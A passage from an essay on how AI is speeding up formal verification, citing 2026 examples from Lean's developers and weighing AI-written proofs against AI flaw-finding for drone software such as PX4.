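In 2023, Tegmark predicted that AI would transform formal verification. Dickson accepted that AI would help to find proofs but expected little help with models and specifications. Evidence from 2026 supports Tegmark on proofs. Lean's developers gave several examples in a June 2026 presentation:

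- Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, verified the part of the Move programming language that checks how programs use references. The work comprised 39,000 lines and took 27 working days with Claude, against an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and filled in routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed a person.
- Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library in Rust and verifying the code as its engineers write it. One of them, Son Ho, said, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."
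- Google is building a tool for proofs about unsafe Rust, the source of about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software. An AI agent has already used it to write unsafe code and prove it sound.

The presentation also reports that Lean's usual method of generating and proving the necessary conditions took disproportionately longer as programs grew. A new framework kept the time proportional to program length in a test with up to 1,000 repeated steps, and the developers considered it essential for programs as large as the messaging app Signal. By November, Google DeepMind's agents had finished their proof about Signal's cryptographic code, so size alone is no longer a convincing reason to leave a parser without a proof.

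Specifications are still hard to write for many programs, as the highway study shows for driving. Memory safety is an exception because "this code never reads or writes outside its own memory" means much the same for a radio parser as for a camera driver. An AI system can start on the proof without first working out what the component is for, so the software around a controller may be a better target for AI-written proofs than the controller's behaviour in traffic.

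But AI also finds flaws quickly, including the dozen in OpenSSL that one system reported. A defender has to prove every component of a flat build and repeat some of the proofs after each update, while an attacker needs only one usable error anywhere in it. None of the projects in Lean's presentation covers a flight controller, and their tools mostly handle Rust, whereas PX4 is largely C++. For now, flaw-finding is likely to stay ahead of proof for the whole of PX4 as it stands. Proof could plausibly get ahead for a small control compartment with a monitor, a few drivers and one message format, because the team can finish the proofs and most updates to the rest of the drone would leave them valid.

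*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that tools which find bugs help attackers as much as defenders, while proofs help only defenders. A team that records "fuzzing found no overflow" as evidence should therefore include the date, the tools and the hours of testing, because a newer AI model may quickly find what an older one missed. A proof that the parser stays within its buffers remains valid until somebody changes the parser, the compiler or the chip.
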